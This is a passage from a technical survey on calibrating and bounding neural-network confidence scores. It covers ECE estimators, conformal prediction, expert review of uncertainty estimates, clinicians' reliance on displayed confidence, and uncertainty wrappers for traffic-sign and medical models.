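Which bias is larger depends on the sample size and the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than the usual bins of equal width. Their own method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The choice of estimator matters in practice because developers use the ECE to choose between correction methods. In a test on ten networks, choosing by the usual ECE led to the best of three corrections only three times, while choosing by the new measure did so seven times. The best correction was itself an estimate, based on smooth curves fitted to the data.

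*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) provides such an interval for a squared version of the ECE. In simulations with only 100 cases, its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the test data many times, missed the true value too often, especially for well-calibrated models.

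A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease had an estimated calibration error of 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. But the interval of Sun and colleagues ran from 0 to 8.27%, so the data are compatible with both perfect calibration and an error of 8%. Sun and colleagues note that a provider can call a model "indistinguishable from being calibrated" if the interval includes zero. This is more likely with a small test set, so the upper end of the interval is more informative than the lower end.

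Larger test sets can settle such questions. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a network with temperature scaling had an error of 5.20%, with an interval from 4.26% to 5.99%. The same type of network trained with a different loss had an error of 7.66% (6.80% to 8.43%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These intervals are valid only for large samples and under the assumption that accuracy varies smoothly with the score. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, wanted upper bounds that hold at any sample size, for classifiers with two classes. Some assumption is unavoidable, because earlier work had shown that even a continuous relation between score and accuracy can vary too wildly for any estimator. They offer two ways out:

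- **Assume that the relation is not too wild.** It is enough, for example, that a higher score never means lower accuracy.
- **Make it smooth.** Adding a little random noise to every score, on the scale of 1.6 percentage points, guarantees that accuracy can't jump between neighbouring scores. On three tasks, the noise hardly affected how well the scores separated the two classes.

With added noise, it still took about ten million labelled cases to bound the calibration error to within one or two percentage points. In theory, halving that margin takes eight times as much data. By comparison, 2,995 cases can be enough to certify an error rate below 0.1%. Calibration error takes more data to bound because it depends on the accuracy at every possible score, whereas an error rate is a single number.

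Ciosek and colleagues also tested the ordinary ECE on four artificial data sets with known answers. It came close to the correct value on three but stayed far off on the fourth, however much data they used.

### What no amount of data can guarantee

A driver cares about the sign ahead, not about a group of signs. Ideally, then, a statistical procedure would give an interval for the chance that the network is right about this particular image. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out what such intervals have to look like if they rest on these premises:

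- The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of images and labels may be.
- The test images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution.
- No exact image has a positive probability of turning up, so images never repeat.
- For a randomly drawn new image, the interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time.

The last premise requires success only on average over images, not for every image. Even so, the interval must then also contain the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) at least 95% of the time.

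Suppose a network has a 50% chance of being right on every image. In a second world, a coin toss has fixed the outcome for each possible image in advance, so the true probability for each image is either 0 or 1. Because no image ever repeats, the data look the same in both worlds, and the procedure produces the same intervals. In the second world, the intervals must nearly always contain the true probability, which is 0 or 1. They therefore nearly always contain 0 or 1 in the first world too, even though the true probability there is 50%.

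Barber's formula gives the minimum average length of such intervals. If the true chance is 50% for every image, the intervals must span at least 95 of the 100 percentage points on average. If the chance of error is 0.3% for every image, they must still average at least three points, ten times the error rate. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of test images.

Perhaps it is enough to know the accuracy among all images with the same score. Gupta and colleagues studied this easier question. They call a predictor f approximately calibrated, with a margin ε and a failure probability α, if

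|P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α

This definition adds a confidence level to calibration. A predictor that meets it has a confidence interval from its score minus ε to its score plus ε.

But if scores can take any value between 0 and 1, two images almost never have the same score, and the argument about the two worlds applies again. For some distributions, the average interval must then be at least 0.5 − α wide, however much data there is. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't remove this limit, because they change scores without merging any. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no one-to-one correction can guarantee, for every network and every distribution, that the margin shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

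This theorem rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data. It does not show that temperature scaling works badly, and it is compatible with Li and Sur's proof for Platt scaling, which relies on such assumptions. Engineers can't verify from a finite sample that these assumptions hold.

### What binning restores

The obstacle disappears if the scores can take only a limited number of values. Histogram binning sorts answers by their original score into, say, ten bins and replaces every score in a bin with the observed accuracy there. Many images then share a score, and estimating the accuracy of each bin is the same simple counting problem as before. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every one of B bins satisfies

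|true accuracy − observed accuracy| ≤ √(2V · ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 · ln(3B/α) / N

where N is the number of test answers in the bin and V their variance, which is a(1 − a) for an observed accuracy a. With ten bins, α = 5%, and 900 right answers out of 1,000 in a bin, the margin is 5.3 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, it is 1.3 points. The Clopper-Pearson method is tighter, with a margin of a little under three points for the bin of 1,000.

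Park and colleagues applied that method to a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, with 20 bins, 20,000 calibration images and a confidence level of 99%. The ECE was 4.79% for the raw softmax scores, 1.66% after temperature scaling and 0.99% after histogram binning. Yet the intervals for the bins allowed an ECE anywhere between 0 and 3.76%, so 20,000 images were too few to rule out an error almost four times the estimate of 0.99%.

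In a second experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether the bounds make a practical difference. They combined a fast, inaccurate network with a slow, accurate one, which took over whenever the fast network's confidence was below a cut-off. They allowed the combination an error rate of up to 24.32%, two points more than the slow network alone. A cut-off based on the observed accuracy in each bin gave an error rate of 24.54%, slightly over the limit. A cut-off based on Clopper-Pearson bounds gave 23.26%, and the combination still needed about a third fewer operations than the slow network. In a test with a simulated robot, however, cut-offs without bounds also met the safety target.

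Binning loses the network's finer distinctions, because all answers in a bin get the same score. Using fewer bins gives each bin more test cases and a tighter bound, but the bound is less informative. Kumar and colleagues reduce this trade-off by fitting a smooth curve first and then giving each bin the average of the curve. These averages vary less by chance than observed accuracies do. With 100 bins, their method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as large on ImageNet.

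In the extreme case, all answers fall into one bin. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, gave every answer of a vision transformer the same confidence, the model's average accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images. On 40,000 other images, this constant had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling, a standard method (0.18% against 2.59%). But like the constant 0.828 in the traffic sign example, it has no resolution, so its Brier score, here summed over all classes, was worse (0.275 against 0.220).

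### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any network and gives a set of possible labels instead of a probability. It makes the set large enough to guarantee that it contains the right label with a chosen probability.

Suppose an engineer wants sets that contain the right label 80% of the time and has nine calibration images. For each image, the engineer notes the softmax probability that the network gave to the true label:

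0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40, 0.05

The eighth-highest value, 0.40, becomes the cut-off. For a new image, the set includes every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.40. If the network assigns 0.97 to "50 km/h", the set contains only that label. If it assigns 0.55 to "50 km/h" and 0.42 to "80 km/h", the set contains both.

The guarantee holds if the ten images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The true label's probability for the new image is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. At eight of these ranks, it is at or above the cut-off, so the set includes the true label with a probability of 80%. Ties can only raise this figure. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but images from before and after a change of camera are not. Li and colleagues accordingly name "no distribution shift" as an assumption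 without which nobody should trust the guarantee of a runtime monitor based on conformal prediction.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. Across calibration sets of nine images, the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

The guarantee also averages over new images. If one sign in ten appears in rain, sets with 90% coverage might contain the right label for 96% of signs in dry weather but only 36% in rain. Barber cites proofs that a guarantee for each input separately is impossible without assumptions, unless the procedure may give uselessly large sets. The guarantee does not help with the misread sign from the beginning either. The network gave "50 km/h" 99.1% and the correct "80 km/h" 0.7%, so the set would contain only the wrong label.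 The guarantee permits some misses like this, and nothing in the set would show that this was one of them.

The usefulness of the sets still depends on the network's scores. Even with random scores, the sets would reach the promised 80%, but they would list about 80% of all labels. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* gives a less extreme example with two CIFAR-100 images. The network's highest softmax score was 1.0 for an easy image and 0.998 for a hard one, although it misclassified the hard image and ranked the true label only 27th. Sets based on these scores would hardly differ in size, so a user would get no warning about the hard image.

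The paper therefore adjusts the scores with information from the logits, which differed much more between the two images. With one common version of conformal prediction at 95% coverage, the adjustment reduced the average size of the prediction sets on CIFAR-100 from 8.2 labels to 6.2. At 90% coverage, the average stayed at 3.1. The coverage was correct with and without the adjustment, which illustrates that a valid coverage guarantee does not show that the underlying scores are good.

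Conformal prediction also fixes the probability and varies the set of labels, whereas engineers often need a bound on the probability that one particular label is wrong, such as the "50 km/h" a car has already chosen. Jöckel and colleagues point out that uncertainty wrappers provide this bound for groups of inputs.

### Whether a large calibration set makes the complaint moot

With enough data, the gap between an estimate and its bound becomes very small. For example, 300 errors in 100,000 cases give an error rate of 0.30% and a 95% upper bound of 0.33%, a difference that affects few decisions. If the network's scores also match its accuracy on a test set of this size, a developer could reasonably ask what a confidence level would add.

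The bound adds little for an average over familiar conditions, but every group for which someone relies on it needs many test cases. If the developer divides the 100,000 images evenly among 20 score bins and 10 kinds of weather, each group contains 500, and even a group without errors supports only a bound of 0.6%. Very low error rates also require many test cases. Certifying fewer than one error in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases without a mistake.

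The count also applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Bensalem and colleagues describe developing such components as a continuous cycle of improvement. Developers have to repeat the test after retraining, and if they used the old test images to guide the changes, those images are no longer an independent sample.

More data from the same source also doesn't correct for a change in conditions. If the test set contains too little rain, a larger set with the same proportion of rain only gives a tighter bound on the error rate for the wrong mix of weather. In the satellite study, a temperature fitted on 400 clean images failed under cloud, and fitting it on 400,000 clean images would not have prevented this.

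A developer can print a bound derived from testing next to the network's score. The confidence level would then come from the number of test errors, and the score would serve only to sort answers into groups.

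## Whether domain experts can review the estimates

Grouping answers by confidence score lets a developer bound each group's error rate, but a domain expert can't judge whether the grouping makes sense. For example, scans with a score between 85% and 90% don't form a medical category. The group may include both small masses in clear images and large masses in blurred ones, and there is no medical reason to expect the same error rate for both.

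An uncertainty estimate is reviewable if a domain expert can inspect its grounds and say whether they are sound. Suppose a network labels a mass on a breast ultrasound "benign" with a score of 87%. A radiologist who wanted to review that figure would ask questions like these:

| Question | An answer the radiologist could judge |
|---|---|
| Which features of this case raise the risk of a mistake? | The mass is small, and a shadow hides its lower edge |
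| On what comparable cases does the figure rest? | 400 small, partly hidden masses with biopsy results, of which the network got 52 wrong |
| Is a known hazard missing? | The figure allows for shadows, but not for the clinic's new ultrasound machine |

A domain expert cannot answer any of these questions from a softmax score. With three classes, logits of 3, 0.4 and 0.4 give the first class a score of 87%, and many different images can produce those logits. The score would also be the same if the developers had never tested the network on a partly hidden mass.

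An explanation of the network's answer doesn't fill this gap. It might highlight the smooth edge of the mass as the reason for "benign" without showing what makes a mistake likely. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with two features, X and Z. The outcome varies around X, and Z is the standard deviation of that variation. A standard explanation attributes the prediction entirely to X, although only Z shows how far off the prediction is likely to be.

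A well-calibrated estimate still gives a radiologist nothing to inspect. Clinicians may rely on it because it has worked well for months, or because a precise percentage looks scientific, so their trust doesn't show that anyone has reviewed it.

### Whether a well-tested number needs review

Jöckel and Kläs's third complaint depends on three claims: that safe use of an estimate requires expert review, that an in-model estimate has no parts an expert can read, and that explanations added later don't supply those parts.

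Expert review may not be necessary. If a developer tests a network on 10,000 representative scans for which it gave confidence scores near 87%, and 87% of its answers are right, a radiologist's opinion of how the scores were calculated won't change that result. Experts can also approve of reasons that turn out to be wrong. Finding out whether shadows cause mistakes, and how many, requires measurement.

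Scores can be correct on average over a representative set of scans but wrong for a particular kind of scan. Suppose 1,000 test scans have scores near 87%, and the network gets 870 of them right. If 40 of these scans contain a heavy shadow and the network gets only 20 of those right, its accuracy is 50% with a shadow and 88.5% without. The 87% score is then badly misleading for a patient whose scan has a shadow. A tester who separates the two groups will find this immediately, but someone must first suggest checking for shadows.

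Engineers cannot test a neural network on every possible input. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that an image network's input can have millions of dimensions, whereas a machine part is exposed to a few forces and torques. In classical engineering, most situations lie between tested ones, and physical laws make the behaviour there predictable. With images, it is hard even to tell whether a new case lies between the tested ones or outside them.

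Experts are therefore needed to say which hazards the tests should cover, but they can do this without understanding the network's calculation. A radiologist can review a list of test conditions and the number of errors under each, even without knowing how the network produces its score. The complaint about reviewability is therefore weaker for a network with thorough, well-documented tests than for one that comes with only a percentage.

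### Whether the missing parts follow from the network

Sicking and colleagues compare a neural network with a car. Engineers know what the battery, the motor and the tyres do, so they can test each part, trace a failure to its cause or add a backup. Like a car, a network has tens of thousands of parts or more, but none of them has a known role, and adding a layer doesn't make the network safer the way a second brake circuit makes a car safer. The same is true of an uncertainty estimator built into the network. Sicking and colleagues therefore propose deriving tests from high-level requirements, such as "do not outline an organ unless 99.5% certain".

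Better presentation would solve part of the problem. A developer could show the number of test cases and errors next to the 87%, which would partly answer the question about comparable cases. But those cases would be comparable only in having similar scores. To show the record for small, partly hidden masses, somebody has to label the test scans by size and shadow. The uncertainty wrapper starts from such labels, and *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* describes the wrapper's decision trees as checkable by domain experts.

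As Kläs noted, training often drops inputs that would help only to predict mistakes, and a better display can't restore that information. The make of the ultrasound machine could be one of these inputs. If the network doesn't use it, a faithful explanation of the network's score can't include it as a risk.

### Explanations of uncertainty

Researchers have developed methods that trace uncertainty to features of the input. One approach looks for a small change to the case that would make the network more certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, use a second network that can generate plausible cases from a short code. Their method, CLUE, starts from the code of the uncertain case and adjusts it to minimise

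uncertainty of the new case + distance from the original case

Without the second network, the search could find a meaningless pattern of noise that happens to lower the first network's uncertainty estimate. For a handwritten digit that might be either of two numbers, CLUE would redraw the ambiguous stroke. The difference between the original and redrawn images then shows where the uncertainty came from.

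Different changes to the same case may each reduce its uncertainty, and a single change may not reveal every important feature. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) therefore extends the method to produce sets of alternative changes and a summary over many cases that practitioners could use in an audit.

Watson and colleagues instead divide the uncertainty among the features, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The rule adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose a model uses two features, smoking and age, and reports these average uncertainties, measured as entropy:

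| Features known | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Smoking | 0.36 |
| Age | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.39 |

Smoking adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.065. Age adds 0.02 or 0.03, so its share is 0.025. The two shares add up to the whole increase of 0.09. The final value of 0.39 is the entropy of a two-class score of 87%, so this method can break down the kind of number the radiologist sees.

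With 40 features, each share depends on more than 500 billion combinations, so in practice engineers use a sample. The shares also depend on the payoff, which is the quantity they divide. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) stresses that different payoffs suit different questions. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues divide the uncertainty that the model reports. If a model is overconfident, its shares add up to too little uncertainty, but the breakdown looks as orderly as a good model's.

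Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, build the breakdown into the estimate itself. They train an extra component to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features, on the assumption that poor reconstruction means an unfamiliar case. The uncertainty is

Σⱼ wⱼ · |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is the value of feature j, x̂ⱼ its reconstruction and wⱼ the feature's importance for the prediction, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution.

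In their example, the network wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Smoking contributes 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. An oncologist who saw this breakdown objected that the data recorded only whether the man smoked, not how much, which a doctor would need to know. This counts as a review because the oncologist identified a hazard missing from the model's inputs. However, the 0.916 is not a probability of error, so the oncologist could criticise the factors behind it but could not say whether it was too high.

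The readable parts did not make the estimate worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the lung cancer data, its AUROC was 84%, compared with 81% for the entropy of the softmax scores, and the difference was well within the margin of error. An in-model estimate can therefore have readable parts, at least when its inputs are facts such as age and smoking. But when the inputs are the pixels of a scan, a highlighted region can direct a radiologist's attention without showing whether the uncertainty comes from a shadow, an unusual shape or the scanner.

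The method also assigns a contribution of zero to any feature that doesn't affect the prediction, which its designers count as a strength. Suppose the inputs include the make of the ultrasound machine, the network ignores it, and mistakes are twice as common with one make. The breakdown will show zero for that feature. This accurately reflects the network, and an alert expert might ask why the make has no effect, but a less alert one would take the zero as reassurance.

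In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether explanations of this kind respond to problems planted in the data. They used a data set with 11 chemical measurements of wines and another of handwritten digits. When they raised one measurement of a wine to an extreme value, the better methods moved it up the ranking of uncertain features by about 70%, for example from tenth place to third. When they inverted patches of a digit image, the altered pixels fell in the ranking on average with every method tested. A radiologist who relied on such a ranking of pixels might therefore overlook a defect in an image.

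Some explanations were also unstable. Schiller and colleagues recomputed the explanation for the same wine with different random numbers. With a sampling-based version of Shapley values, the order of the features was almost unrelated from one run to the next (rank correlation of about 0.01). They had expected this method to do badly because it violates an assumption of their approach. Methods that use the network's gradients gave nearly the same order every time, with correlations of about 0.97.

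### Tests with people

Watson and colleagues and Schiller and colleagues tested their methods only on data. Antorán and colleagues ran an experiment with machine learning graduate students, ten for each version of the survey. The students saw one case a network was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then had to predict whether it would be certain about a third. The cases concerned law school applicants and criminal defendants.

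| Source of the "certain" case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by another person | 62% |
| Picked at random | 62% |
| Simple calculation from the network's slope | 53% |

CLUE clearly helped the students predict the network's behaviour, and the slope-based explanation was worse than a random example. But the students were not judging that behaviour. Someone who notices that a network is always certain about first-time offenders can predict its certainty perfectly without knowing whether it is justified. Antorán and colleagues also note that the students lacked expertise in admissions and criminal justice, so they were not qualified to judge.

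Wang and colleagues tested explanations with only five experts. Each saw nine images of blood cells with the network's label and its uncertainty, and rated their agreement. They then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty, and reported whether this changed their confidence in the label.

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the network in 12 of the 30 responses about wrong labels. That is 40%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 23% to 59%. The interval assumes that the 30 responses were independent, but they came from only five experts. The explanations tended to raise confidence in correct labels and lower it in wrong labels with high uncertainty.

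The effect was mixed in the dangerous cases, where the label was wrong and the uncertainty low. In four of 15 responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong label and said this was because the explanation matched their own sources of doubt. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the explanations were meaningful, but it also shows how a plausible explanation can increase experts' trust in a wrong answer whose estimated uncertainty is far too low.

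Few studies have asked domain experts to audit an uncertainty estimator. A direct test would give radiologists several estimators, some with a planted flaw such as a missing hazard, and count how many flaws they find. Without such results, the claim that experts can't review in-model estimates rests mainly on how networks are built, and the claim that explanations solve the problem has hardly any support.

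### How displayed confidence affects decisions

Researchers know far more about how people react to a displayed score. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone and then with a network that was 81% accurate. In later stages, they also saw the probability of each diagnosis and the suspected location of the tumour. Each stage had ten images.

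High confidence scores substantially increased the clinicians' trust, but also led them to rely too much on the network, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, they agreed with it less often and took longer. Caution is the right response to a low score, although images with low scores are probably harder and would take longer anyway. All participants completed the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have influenced the comparison between them.

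Rezaeian and colleagues also cite earlier work that is more favourable to displayed scores, including a study in which the scores helped people adjust their trust to the reliability of each prediction. The difference may depend on how good the scores are, since a high score can help people decide when to rely on a network only if the network is right more often when its score is high.

An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Among about 208 participants, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to people's confidence in their decisions or to how much they said they relied on the system. However, people were about 0.25 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, but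 only 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

People also seem to adopt the displayed confidence as their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that when people made decisions with AI advice, their final confidence was much closer to the AI's than their initial confidence had been, particularly when they followed the advice. This weakens the clinician's role as a safeguard, because if an overconfident score makes the radiologist more confident too, the hospital no longer has two independent opinions.

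Explanations of the answer itself can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen over the course of the experiment. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the sample could have been too small to detect a slight benefit.

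Users of language models often see no score and have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 participants questions with a model's explanation of each answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

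Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. The researchers then had the models phrase their explanations with low, medium or high certainty. When the phrasing matched the internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

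The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In everyday use, where easy questions are more common, people may overestimate accuracy by less. The models are also several generations old. The effect of length will probably last longer, since it depends on how people read rather than on what a particular model can do.

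### Experts' doubts and the network's

A radiologist might review a network's score by comparing it with how unsure they are about the scan. That would work best if people and networks found the same cases difficult. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this with 480 lay annotators. For each image, the annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it showed each digit.

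One of the two data sets consisted of artificial images that blend two digits, with labels generated by a network. For about a third of these images, the annotators' most common answer differed from the network's label. Small networks trained on the generated labels did not match the annotators' uncertainty, whereas networks trained on the annotators' own answers were unsure about much the same images. Developers therefore can't assume that human and network uncertainty will match, because this depends on the training labels. Digits are a simple case, and Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used small networks, so agreement could be quite different for medical scans.

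Experts can also contribute their doubts during training. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, train one ensemble on ordinary labels and then fine-tune a copy of it on the shares of experts who chose each label. For two classes and K networks in each ensemble, the uncertainty is

(1/K) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/K) · Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

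where pᵢ are the probabilities from the first ensemble, p̄ is their average and qᵢ are the probabilities from the copy. The first term measures disagreement among the networks, and the second measures how ambiguous the case is. If seven of ten experts see a tumour and the copy has learned to predict 70%, the second term is 0.21. A network trained only on the majority's verdict might predict 99%, which would make it 0.01.

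On four medical tasks, this estimate outperformed the next best method by 50% for classifying images, 9% for answering medical questions, and 49% and 7% for outlining structures in images on two data sets. Khalin and colleagues judged the estimates by how much the error rate falls when the most uncertain cases go to an expert. The gains therefore reflect how well the estimate ranks cases by uncertainty, not whether a score of 87% corresponds to an actual probability of 87%.

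Experts' votes improve the estimate but don't make it reviewable. A vote of seven to three shows that the experts disagreed, but not why, for example that three of them couldn't see the lower edge of the mass. To answer the radiologist's first question, the developers would also have to collect the experts' reasons.

### What the law and safety standards ask

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to state the systems' accuracy and how they measured it. People who oversee these systems must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A bare estimate of 87% would be a weak basis for meeting these duties, but the Act doesn't require an uncertainty estimate for each answer, let alone a reviewable one broken down by hazard.

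Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

Assurance cases, a format from safety engineering, suit expert review better than a single score does. In an assurance case, developers set out a structured argument that a system is safe and support each step with evidence such as test results. Sicking and colleagues describe how researchers have adapted this approach to machine learning. A radiologist reading such a document could see that the developers tested the network on partly hidden masses but not on the clinic's new machine, and could object before the clinic scans the first patient.

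## Estimates made outside the network, and how they compare

Engineers can count a network's mistakes in rain, in fog or behind a dirty lens, and attach the error rate for the current conditions to each new answer. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, built the uncertainty wrapper on this idea. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty:

- **Model fit.** The network has learned the task imperfectly and misreads some signs even in good conditions.
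- **Input quality.** Something about the current image, such as rain or distance, makes a mistake more likely than usual.
- **Scope.** The car is outside the conditions for which the developers built and tested the network, for example in a country with different signs.

The overall error rate on a test set reflects only model fit. A wrapper adds a decision tree for input quality and a separate check for scope.

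### From road conditions to bounds

To build a wrapper for a traffic sign network, engineers list conditions that might cause misreadings and find a way to measure each one in the car. For rain, Gerber and colleagues suggest a rain sensor or a separate network trained to detect rain. The engineers then run the traffic sign network on labelled images, recording the conditions for each image and whether the answer was right. A decision tree sorts these records by a series of splits, such as "more than 2 mm of rain an hour". The training algorithm picks splits that separate conditions with few mistakes from conditions with many.

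The engineers can't take the error rates from these same images, because the algorithm chose the splits to fit them. They run fresh images through the finished tree and count the mistakes in each leaf, as the final groups are called. The Clopper-Pearson method then turns each count into an upper bound. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Conditions | Images | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Bound at 99% |
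|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, little rain | 6,000 | 6 | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| Clean lens, heavy rain | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Dirty lens, sign nearby | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Dirty lens, sign far away | 200 | 30 | 15% | 22% |

When the lens is dirty and the sign is far away, the wrapper gives the network's answer an uncertainty bound of 22%, even if the softmax score is 99%. A single bound for all 8,100 images would be about 1.1%, which is nearly five times too high for the best conditions and far too low for the worst.

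Only the fresh images have to be representative of conditions on the road. In their pedestrian detection study, Gerber and colleagues built the tree using evenly varied simulated weather, to include plenty of bad weather. They calculated the bounds using weather drawn from ten years of recorded observations.

The scope check can be as simple as comparing the car's satellite position with a map. If there is a chance s that the car is outside the scope, and q is the bound on the error rate inside it, then assuming the worst about everything outside gives

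chance of a mistake ≤ s + (1 − s) · q

With s = 5% and q = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. If the car is certainly outside the scope, the bound is 100%, which means that nothing is known about the answer and it could still be correct.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel link each step to part of the Brier score. Scope checks reduce variance, grouping the inputs increases resolution, and fresh data improve reliability. The confidence level makes overconfidence less likely.

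### What a finer tree costs

More splits can separate conditions more precisely, but they leave fewer images in each leaf. The table shows the bounds for leaves in which the network made no mistakes at all:

| Images in the leaf | Bound at 99% | Bound at 99.9% | Bound at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 16.8% |

Dividing a leaf of 1,600 images into eight leaves of 200 raises the bound from 0.29% to 2.3%, even though the network has made no mistakes on any of the images. The split is worthwhile only if it separates conditions with different error rates.

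Kläs noted that cases with a particular quality problem may be scarce in a representative sample and difficult to collect. For example, if dense fog occurs in one image in a thousand, engineers need about 200,000 representative images to obtain 200 foggy ones.

Engineers can instead add artificial fog or rain to ordinary photographs. The bounds then hold for the artificial weather, but on the road only to the extent that real fog or rain causes the same mistakes.

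### Comparisons with other estimates

Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with softmax scores and deep ensembles in a 2021 benchmark on traffic signs. The wrapper's Brier score was slightly worse, mainly because of its low resolution. According to Gerber and colleagues, the benchmark also covered less favourable conditions, such as limited training data, where wrappers were especially useful.

The Brier score ignores a wrapper's confidence level and penalizes its caution. In the invented leaf with a 15% error rate, the 22% bound worsens the score by about 0.005. An estimate of 8% would worsen it by the same amount, although it would be dangerously low for a car that relies on it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the networks' calibrated scores ranked images better, but it doesn't show which estimate is safer to act on.

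In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues compared wrappers with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels, and with an in-model method. Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates of the chance that a particular answer was wrong. Conformal prediction was not designed for that task, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

For producing sets of labels, combining the two outside-model methods worked best. The resulting sets adapted better to the difficulty of each input, and their coverage was more even across kinds of input. This makes sense because plain conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, while a wrapper already distinguishes between conditions such as rain and dry weather.

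### Feeding the network's output into a wrapper

A network's confidence score can be one of the factors in the tree. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the bound comes from counting mistakes. Suppose answers with a score of 98% are wrong 10% of the time in rain. If the tree puts these answers in their own leaf, the bound for that leaf will be above 10%.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, similarly used the network's earlier answers. A car usually photographs a sign several times as it approaches, and the system can take a majority vote over the network's answers for those images. On series of ten images with nine kinds of artificial defects, such as rain, haze and motion blur, voting reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%.

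The chance that the vote is wrong is harder to estimate. If the wrapper gives each of three frames a 10% chance of error, multiplying the three gives 0.1%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent. A dirty lens affects all three frames, so the errors are likely to occur together.

Groß and colleagues instead added four factors to the tree. These were the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty behind the winning answer. The table compares the results for the same majority votes:

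| Estimate for the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame's estimate | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
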